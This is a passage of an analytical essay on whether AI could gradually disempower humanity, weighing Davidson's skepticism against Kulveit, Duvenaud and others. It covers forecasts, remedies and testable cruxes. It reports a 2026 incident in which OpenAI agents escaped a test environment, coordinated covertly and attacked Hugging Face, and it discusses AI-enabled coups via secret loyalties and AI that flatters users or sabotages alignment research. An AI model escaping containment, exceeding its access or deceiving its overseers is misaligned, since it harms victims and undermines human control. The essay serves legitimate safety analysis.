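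The same could happen with influence. If people's share of important decisions fell by 2% a year, it would drop by about 40% in each 25-year generation. After 75 years, people would make only 22% of those decisions, but someone with a 40-year career would have worked through only about half of that period.

Davidson writes that cultures often change radically because older people die, and he doesn't expect that kind of turnover during disempowerment. If disempowerment took only five or ten years, as some proponents expect, nearly every adult would remember how things used to be. A commenter replies that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch. Organizations can also lose this memory quickly. If a fifth of an agency's staff leave each year, only about a third of those who remember working without AI will still be there after five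 years.

Proponents who expect a fast transition therefore can't rely fully on the generational version of this argument. But a faster transition also leaves less time to act.

Kulveit and colleagues add that prosperity could hide the loss of human influence. A country where AI makes most of the decisions might have rapid growth, less crime and better public services, so by the usual measures nothing would need correcting.

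### A weaker motive and weaker means

Davidson's argument about motives works best if everyone is about to lose everything, but people rarely face such a stark choice. A co-author of the original paper suggests in the comments that a leader might accept being rich and powerful for a century in return for letting an AI take over afterward. Rivals might then have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

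People's ability to act also declines. Strikes become less effective as AI takes over the work, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down protests before they put any pressure on it. It could do this when people have the most reason to protest.

AI advisers could make up for some of this if they told people the truth about what was happening. Arguing the other side, Davidson imagines people gradually choosing AI products that flatter them and play down future risks. In this scenario, rigorous studies show that these products are less truthful, but their users treat the warnings as attacks. Countries also fail to agree on limits because neither side's AI can verify the other's without seeing secret code. Davidson finds this story unlikely but more convincing than he expected.

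### The response to the Hugging Face attack

Events in 2026 tested how quickly AI companies and governments can correct a failure. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was an abrupt act by misaligned AI rather than gradual disempowerment, but correcting either requires someone to notice a problem and change course.

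| Date | What happened, or is due to happen | Days since the main attack began |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 2026 | Main attack begins | 0 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 11 |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility | 13 |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces new safeguards and a two-week pause | 41 |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces a second pause | 79 |
| September 29 | White House announces an accord with AI companies | 83 |
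| December 31 | Companies' deadline to form safety teams and hire outside auditors | 176 |
| January 31, 2027 | Companies' deadline for minimum internal standards | 207 |

OpenAI was slow to notice but acted quickly once it did. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

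The August pause covered only some training, and OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) stayed on hold afterward. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes new monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't rule out a problem in another 30 minutes, they must stop the run. The safeguards add about 20% to the computing cost of some training. OpenAI said they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

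These changes weren't enough. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. Hours later, it announced that it had paused training again. A research model had also gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on October 1.

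On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI described matching their rigor for AI as an aspiration. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access and could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It had also begun letting four outside organizations assess its safeguards from inside the company, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

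The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump said in September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes." The accord his administration announced that month had no deadlines until officials agreed on dates with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

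Skeptics can reasonably count the response to the Hugging Face attack as evidence that correction works. Within six weeks, a leading company had accepted delays and higher costs, and within six months it and five others had agreed to hire outside auditors. Still, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) stresses that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

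The attack was also much easier to respond to than a slow loss of influence would be. Its date, victim and culprit could be identified, and investigators could read the agents' recorded reasoning. OpenAI could stop the agents without cutting off a service that customers depended on. Even so, the more gradual activities that led to the attack went unnoticed for longer. They began in May, about two months before OpenAI found out what its agents were doing.

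Under the new controls, the companies promised to monitor whether models "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That check would not detect a gradual loss of human skill. An AI system that sorts benefit claims as its agency asked could pass every year while the agency's staff forgot how to sort claims themselves.

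### Leaded gasoline and the ozone layer

American companies began selling leaded gasoline in 1923. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery. Several places banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. A government panel then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

The deaths brought a response within months, but the slower harm to everyone who breathed exhaust from leaded gasoline went on for decades. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that this harm would develop so gradually that the public would recognize it only after buying large numbers of cars that needed the fuel. Industry-funded researchers found lead in people everywhere and concluded that it was natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount.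 The United States began reducing lead in gasoline in the 1970s and banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

Governments moved much faster to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. They could show this because the station had kept records since the 1950s. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and they have since phased out nearly all of these chemicals. But scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

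The ozone case supports Davidson, because people studied a slow harm, understood it and stopped it. But they had good records, only a few companies made most CFCs, and those companies could develop substitutes. A thinner ozone layer also didn't make it harder for anyone to vote, strike or sue, so the people at risk had as much power to demand a treaty in 1987 as in 1974.

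## Would the result be everyone losing power, or a few people gaining it?

Davidson expects people to correct their mistakes partly because he expects some of them to stay powerful. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he writes that he knows of no version of the argument that works without relying crucially on misaligned AI, ends with everyone losing power instead of a few people gaining it, and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup carried out with AI. He therefore sees gradual disempowerment as a useful way of thinking about misalignment and power concentration, not as an important risk of its own.

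Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If each of those had a 20% chance, this outcome would have a 2% chance. He spent only a couple of days on the post and calls it very rough, so the figure is mostly an impression. David Krueger, a co-author of the original paper, objected that a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup. Davidson agreed and qualified his claim.

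### What counts as aligned AI?

Kulveit replied to Davidson that whether the thesis is true depends on what "aligned" means. In the usual sense, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and doesn't egregiously mishandle conflicts between those wishes. In a much more demanding sense, it does what humanity would want after careful reflection. The thesis is close to true by definition in this second sense, because such an AI wouldn't help take power from people who would object on reflection. Kulveit thinks the thesis is false in the usual sense.

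Davidson disagrees with him there too, and also suspects that mild misalignment wouldn't last. AI systems that were honest enough to do good alignment research would help build better-aligned successors, and systems that sabotaged the research would bring back the familiar risk of a takeover.

Duvenaud's own forecast is fairly close to Davidson's. In his interview with Wiblin, he said that most likely either society will go some way toward gradual disempowerment and then fail at alignment, or a faster takeover will come first.

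### A few dozen people with good advice

Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if their AI were aligned. He thinks dozens of people control the countries and companies that matter most. Like the owners of capital, they could rely on truthful AI advisers to warn them. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed for them, then take charge of whatever the systems won.

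These leaders also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cheating less attractive. Suppose two leaders each gain 3 in every year that both hold back. If one secretly races ahead, that leader gains 5 that year but only 1 in each later year, because the other stops cooperating. Over ten years, a leader would gain 30 by holding back, but only 14 by racing ahead in the first year. If a year of racing won a permanent lead worth 5 a year, however, it would bring 50, and the threat of retaliation would not deter it. Davidson's argument therefore works best if no single breakthrough can secure a permanent lead.

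In 2026, six American companies accepted the same deadline for hiring outside auditors, which gives him some support. But auditors cost these companies little, and a single government brought the companies together. Rival governments have moved much more slowly on autonomous weapons.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had made a broader version of the argument in comments on the original paper. He expects people to ask their AI systems what a proposed way of running a company or government would lead to, and he expects shareholders, directors and voters to choose something else if people would lose all control. He makes an exception for problems that people can solve only by acting together, since someone may see a disaster coming and still be unable to prevent it alone. Another commenter adds three conditions: AI systems don't lie egregiously, they don't gain strong property rights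 before people are confident of the systems' values, and no world war breaks out. He thinks any of these conditions would be hard to restore once lost.

Duvenaud doubts that good advice would be enough. He asks why leaders so often choose bad advisers today, and points to examples collected by the researcher Steven Byrnes. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would hurt Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway. Leaders can also avoid asking an AI about things they don't want to hear.

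### Institutions that escape their leaders

Kulveit thinks Davidson misunderstands how institutions work. He doesn't believe that a few dozen people control large states and companies, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves her. A chief executive gets money and status as long as she keeps the company growing, and the board replaces her if she stops.

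The US government would face a dilemma if AI systems were built to serve institutions. If its AI serves the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, with no person really in control. Having the AI serve the president instead would move the country a long way from a republic toward a personal dictatorship, which citizens and much of the government would resist.

Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. These questions have force for a company with one controlling owner, who could order a change. The answers are less clear for a constitutional government, which divides authority among courts, agencies and legislators so that no one can rewrite its goals alone. That division helps prevent a dictatorship, but it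 could also make it hard for anyone to take back control from the AI.

Davidson doesn't think handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that if AI were aligned and more competent than people, insisting on human decisions might be like letting a ten-year-old make them. Kulveit's dilemma is a reasonable reply, because whether the handover benefits the public depends on whose wishes the AI follows.

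### Two teams and an unsolved bargain

In an exchange with Greenblatt, Krueger illustrated the effect of competition with two teams, each made up of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Whichever team is more powerful survives. Krueger predicted that Team A would win and that its people would no longer be in power.

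Greenblatt replied that B needn't fall behind if its AI is aligned. The AI could compete exactly as A's does, spend a little on keeping its people safe, and let them decide later what to do with the winnings. He then considered what would happen if alignment were unsolved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three, and whoever is ahead wins everything. B spends a month on safety research, which has a 50% chance of working. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is

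(3 − 1)/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

compared with 1/2 if it had aligned AI from the start. Greenblatt concludes that B's problem is a failure of alignment, not gradual disempowerment.

The calculation assumes that B makes a sacrifice for safety only once. Krueger expects companies to have to choose repeatedly between safer AI and more capable AI. They might know how to build aligned systems but use others that are cheaper or faster to build. Davidson would call this misalignment. He and Krueger disagree more about what to call it and how likely it is than about whether it could happen.

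Krueger also objects that even well-informed leaders may fail to reach a deal, because there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose two countries would gain 100 between them by slowing down. The country in the lead demands 70 because it is giving up more, and the other demands 50 because it wants equal treatment. Their demands total 120, so they may reach no deal even though any split would leave both better off. Leaders may also knowingly trade the distant future for present power.

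Duvenaud adds that companies will run much of the AI, and that their shareholders needn't intend the result. In his example, people own shares in companies that compete to produce the most effective clickbait. An owner who dislikes clickbait can sell her shares, but the company will keep making it. In the interview, he likewise worries less about one political party taking power and keeping it than about competition leaving every party little choice.

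### Twenty companies and a forgiving culture

Davidson also tries to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 companies develop frontier AI, hundreds more adapt it for customers, and the United States, China, the EU and the Middle East each have their own systems. These systems don't seek power, but they spend some of their effort on goals that nobody else values. Companies that tolerate this do better than those that don't.

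People then adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing. They say that a paperclip-making AI may be putting the resources to good use, that AI is humanity's rightful successor, or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. Those who disagree start fewer AI companies because they oppose building AI, so their share of the wealth shrinks. Some eventually adopt the prevailing beliefs so that they can compete with a clear conscience.

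The elite in this story consists of hundreds of executives, owners and officials, many of whom distrust one another too much to accept even a good deal. They also have less reason to act than Davidson's few dozen leaders, because they don't expect to die and will lose only the chance to decide what humanity does with its long-term future.

Davidson then considers the same scenario, assuming alignment is solved. Companies could build truthful AI but stop offering it because it makes them look bad, and eventually even their own staff have no access to it. The few people who still have truthful advisers own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose the important votes. Davidson still thinks this is unlikely, because companies need AI to be truthful wherever they can check its answers, and he thinks this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Their employees would also want truthful models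 for themselves.

Davidson expects power to be more concentrated than in this scenario, which would make coordination easier. This affects what the skeptic can claim, because part of his reason for thinking that somebody will keep control is that most people will already have lost it.

### Seizing power and drifting into it

A small group could take power deliberately. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, and governments and armies would then adopt the models without knowing about it. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan an operation that nobody else could match.

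All three reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, and their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. A smaller plot is also easier to keep secret. If each conspirator has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, a conspiracy of 500 has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, its chance of staying secret rises to about 90%.

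Power could also concentrate without anyone planning it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that states and companies will lose their reasons to invest in people once AI supplies the revenue. Existing wealth would also become harder to challenge. A rich investor today needs talented founders, who may become rich and powerful themselves. With capable enough AI, she could fund hundreds of AI-run startups instead and keep the proceeds.

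Duvenaud describes how even a well-meaning government could gradually become repressive. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, he told Wiblin, a state might have to restrict protest to survive. People living on government payments might also support limits on one another's influence, since a larger share for one group could mean less for another. He admits this argument is weaker if everyone can campaign for larger payments overall.

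The two routes can overlap. Laine regards coups as the most sudden form of the intelligence curse. A coup would also be easier once machines had gradually replaced soldiers. Duvenaud points out that slow change makes it harder to tell a power grab from an ordinary attempt to keep up with competitors, since people start companies and political parties all the time.

Neither route guarantees that people will stay in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and have few people to control it. Drago and Laine expect the powerful organizations in their scenario to be under human control "at least for a while."

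### What most people would lose

If Davidson is right and 1,000 people end up with nearly all the power, more than 99.9999% of humanity would still have lost it. A skeptic therefore can't use his thesis to show that most people would keep their power. Extinction does look less likely under human rulers than under AI systems with alien goals, because humans need air and food, usually have families they care about, and may listen to appeals from other people.

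But their subjects' lives could vary enormously. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and both were poor autocracies in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that such rulers spend on welfare according to the threats they see to their rule, and Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in Dhofar until the mid-1970s. A ruler with a loyal robot army would have less to fear from a rebellion, and so less reason to spend on welfare.

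Concentrated power could also last. Drago and Laine cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who concluded that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. They imagine a future in which someone has power because an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

### Which remedies help with both?

The two diagnoses sometimes call for opposite measures.

| Measure | Does it stop a few people gaining power? | Does it stop everyone losing power? |
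|---|---|---|
| AI that reliably obeys its operator | No, and it could help a coup | Partly |
| Tests for hidden goals and loyalties | Yes | Yes, if misaligned AI is the cause |
| Wider access to advanced AI | Yes | Uncertain, because more rivals must cooperate |
| Agreements among leading companies and states | They could entrench those who sign | Yes, if everyone keeps to them |
| A human owner for every AI-run company | Hardly, since the few are human | Partly |
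| Truthful AI advisers for citizens as well as leaders | Partly | Partly |

Wider access to AI involves the sharpest conflict, because spreading it among more groups makes plots harder but also makes agreements more likely to fail. Drago and Laine want AI to spread widely and oppose putting one government project in charge of it, arguing that whoever ran the project would control the economy. But if each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three companies and only 36% with 20. Wider access could also give more people dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons.

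Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes a compromise in which regulators would make AI companies let outside firms retrain their models, with a safeguard against uses such as bioweapons. Those firms could compete to offer AI that was loyal to its user, while the developers kept most of their profits. He also wants everyone to have an AI representative that gives advice and pursues their interests, and thinks this would mostly solve the problem if it came early enough.

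Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks giving each person an AI representative would help but wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments would have representatives too, and could afford much better ones. A person suing a large company today faces a stronger legal team, but can sometimes outwit it because its lawyers are human. A cheap AI might have little chance against an expensive one. A company's AI systems could also share information and pursue one strategy, while millions of personal representatives pursued different goals. Kulveit concludes that people would need a state committed to preserving their power.

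A commenter on Greenblatt's proposals asks what an AI representative could do for a manual worker who has been replaced by robots and has nothing to bargain with. The commenter also expects governments and companies to undermine any system that gave everyone a loyal AI. Another reader replies that the powerful aren't a single group, so some of them might defend the system against others. This is more promising for the worker while she can still vote, because rival politicians would have a reason to bargain with her representative.

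## What evidence would tell the two sides apart?

Skeptics usually offer several safeguards against disempowerment. They argue that people will own capital if wages fall, that the law will hold someone responsible for the AI if owners lose control, and that voters will demand a better law if the existing one is too weak. Several safeguards are much safer than one, provided they would fail for different reasons.

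### Safeguards that fail together

Take five safeguards: well-paid work, ownership of capital, legal responsibility, democratic resistance and the correction of mistakes. Suppose each has a 40% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%.

But all five may depend on the leverage people have while their work is necessary. So suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that human work stops being necessary, and that each safeguard then fails 80% of the time. The chance that all five fail is at least

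0.4 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. Each safeguard can still have a 40% chance of failing overall, if it fails two times in 15 when human work stays necessary. Someone who examined the safeguards one at a time would see no difference, yet losing all of them has become about 13 times as likely.

Having one safeguard that doesn't depend on human work would help a lot. If one of the five failed 40% of the time whether or not anyone needed workers, the chance of losing all five would fall to under 7%. Skeptics would like elections to be that safeguard, but no country has yet tried to sustain them without depending on its people's work.

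In this example, it is also clear what we would most like to know. If we learned that human work would stay necessary, the chance of losing all five safeguards would drop to about 1 in 24,000. If we learned that it wouldn't, the chance would rise to 33%. (The first figure is far too optimistic for the real world, where a war or a financial crisis could also damage several safeguards at once.)

### What both sides already expect

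An observation can't settle a dispute if both sides expected it. Suppose a reader thinks proponents and skeptics are equally likely to be right, and that proponents gave a 99% chance that AI use would keep rising while skeptics gave 95%. When it does rise, her confidence in the proponents should increase only from 50% to 51%. If proponents had instead given an event a 60% chance and skeptics 15%, seeing it happen should make her 80% confident. The steady rise in business adoption is therefore weak evidence for either side, and so is the decline in labor's share of income, which began long before AI could have caused it.

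Some people who disagree about how fast AI will change the world have written down expectations they share. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research. The piece followed a workshop that July, where participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Their dispute is about speed, so it covers only part of the argument over gradual disempowerment.

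Both camps thought that AI might match or beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that at the end of 2029 it might still fail at booking a flight to Paris. So neither a record benchmark score nor a failure at a simple task should change many minds. They agreed that "strong AGI," which can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI wouldn't be able to discover new science independently.

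The prediction about science already looks doubtful after Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. The agreement about timing no longer holds either. In the joint piece, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it much sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

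Even impressive engineering by AI may not tell the two sides apart. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips at once. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models.

### Observations that should change minds

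The table lists five cruxes, the disputed premises that would change a person's conclusion if they were settled the other way.

| Crux | What should move a skeptic | What should move a proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI fully substitute for human work? | Companies run by AI alone do as well as similar ones with staff, and AI takes over newly invented tasks within months | Years after AI beats experts on nearly every test, companies still can't run a whole department without people |
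| Can AI supervise AI? | Insurers charge no more to cover AI that no person checks, and companies dismiss their checkers | Human checkers keep catching serious errors that AI checkers miss, even as models improve |
| Will institutions serve people they don't need? | Governments that rely less on taxing work become harder to vote out or sue | Such governments keep losing elections and court cases, and accept the results |
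| Can owners direct their wealth? | Owners who overrule an AI manager can't get their money out, or lose so much that they stop trying | Owners regularly overrule AI managers at little cost |
| Do rules bind under rivalry? | Governments drop costly limits on AI when a rival pulls ahead | Rival powers keep a costly limit for years, even when one could gain by breaking it |

Generous benefits don't appear in the third row because a government can pay people well and still ignore them.

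Theahura thinks the first row is the only fundamental disagreement left. That is a good reason to study it most closely, but resolving it wouldn't settle the others. Davidson, for example, expects wages to disappear but some people to stay in control.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson also makes a testable prediction about culture. He expects people exploited by AI to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who use it well. If he is right, manipulative AI products should lose customers as the harm becomes obvious. It would weaken his argument if these products kept gaining customers, including among successful people.

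Evidence on the third and fourth rows could arrive too late, since voters may already have lost their leverage by the time a government becomes hard to vote out. But owners can get some evidence early. Once a year, an investor could order her AI manager to sell a tenth of her assets and return the money, even if it advised against selling. If the process became slower or more expensive each year, she would have a warning while she still controlled the other nine tenths.

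On the fifth row, the two camps in the joint piece already agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making. If a government gave AI such control anyway because a rival had done so, skeptics would have a strong reason to reconsider.

### When might AI replace people in nearly all work?

The newest forecasts on the first crux differ by more than 20 years.

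The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts the most. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress substantially.

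Their biggest reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. From this they calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast therefore relies heavily on one uncertain measurement.

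Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. If it can, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely.

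The largest panel is even more conservative. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person.

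| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
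| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same event | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so it implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039.

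Different definitions explain only some of this spread. The panel sets a lower standard of skill than the AI Futures Project but predicts a much later date. The panel has also underestimated the pace of progress on at least one recent question. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

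This seems to be part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. That is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but errors in 18-month forecasts don't show how much earlier.

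Events will soon give some evidence about whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right. A reader who started out trusting them equally should become about 62% confident in Erdil if there is no intelligence explosion before 2029, and 71% confident in Kokotajlo if there is one. This assumes Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an explosion by then. Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and fold laundry with robots at roughly human speed, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

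Even if people agreed on AI's abilities, they could still disagree about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, among others. According to figures reproduced in the trade magazine HCAMag, the economists' median forecast for the share of American adults working or looking for work in 2050 was 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid, compared with 62.6% in 2025. But the middle 80% of their forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 45.5% to 61%, a spread nearly four times as large as the difference between the two medians.

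### Three feasible studies

Researchers could follow how governments treat their citizens as they rely less on taxing wages. Ireland would be a useful case because, unlike most oil states, it was a secure democracy before its windfall from corporate tax. That tax supplied about a ninth of Ireland's tax revenue in 2014 and more than a quarter in 2023, much of it from a few American companies. Researchers could compare Ireland with similar countries before and after the windfall to see whether its government became harder to remove, complied less with court rulings or neglected services that mainly help workers.

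This study couldn't show what happens when a government hardly needs its people. Irish workers still pay a lot of tax, and the American companies employ many of them. If governments stop listening to their citizens only when wage taxes fall below a tenth of revenue, countries where those taxes still supply a third or more would show no effect.

A second study could test whether companies need people to run them. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduces CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers will regularly give AI long, messy tasks in the real world. In the first task, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. It made two errors, and a person had to fix one of them.

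Andon Market is a similar experiment, but it has no comparison group. Researchers could randomly assign 300 small online shops to human managers, AI managers checked by a person, or AI managers checked by another AI. After a year, they could compare profits, serious errors and how often people had to step in. This would provide evidence on the first two cruxes.

But a better model might make the results out of date. The study could also miss rare disasters. If each AI-run shop had a 1 in 1,000 chance of one during the year, a group of 100 would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. And success at running a shop would be weak evidence that AI could run a ministry, where people disagree about what counts as success.

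The third study would ask forecasters what would follow if a premise were true. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance of democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies. The institute could ask for that estimate twice, first assuming that the share of revenue from taxes on work falls by ten percentage points by 2035, and then assuming that it doesn't. If skeptics and proponents gave similar answers, they would know that their disagreement was about whether work will lose its value.

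AI could produce thousands of such forecasts cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because taxes on work will either fall by that much or not, and nobody will see the alternative. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't prove that lower taxes on work cause backsliding, since a recession could cause both.
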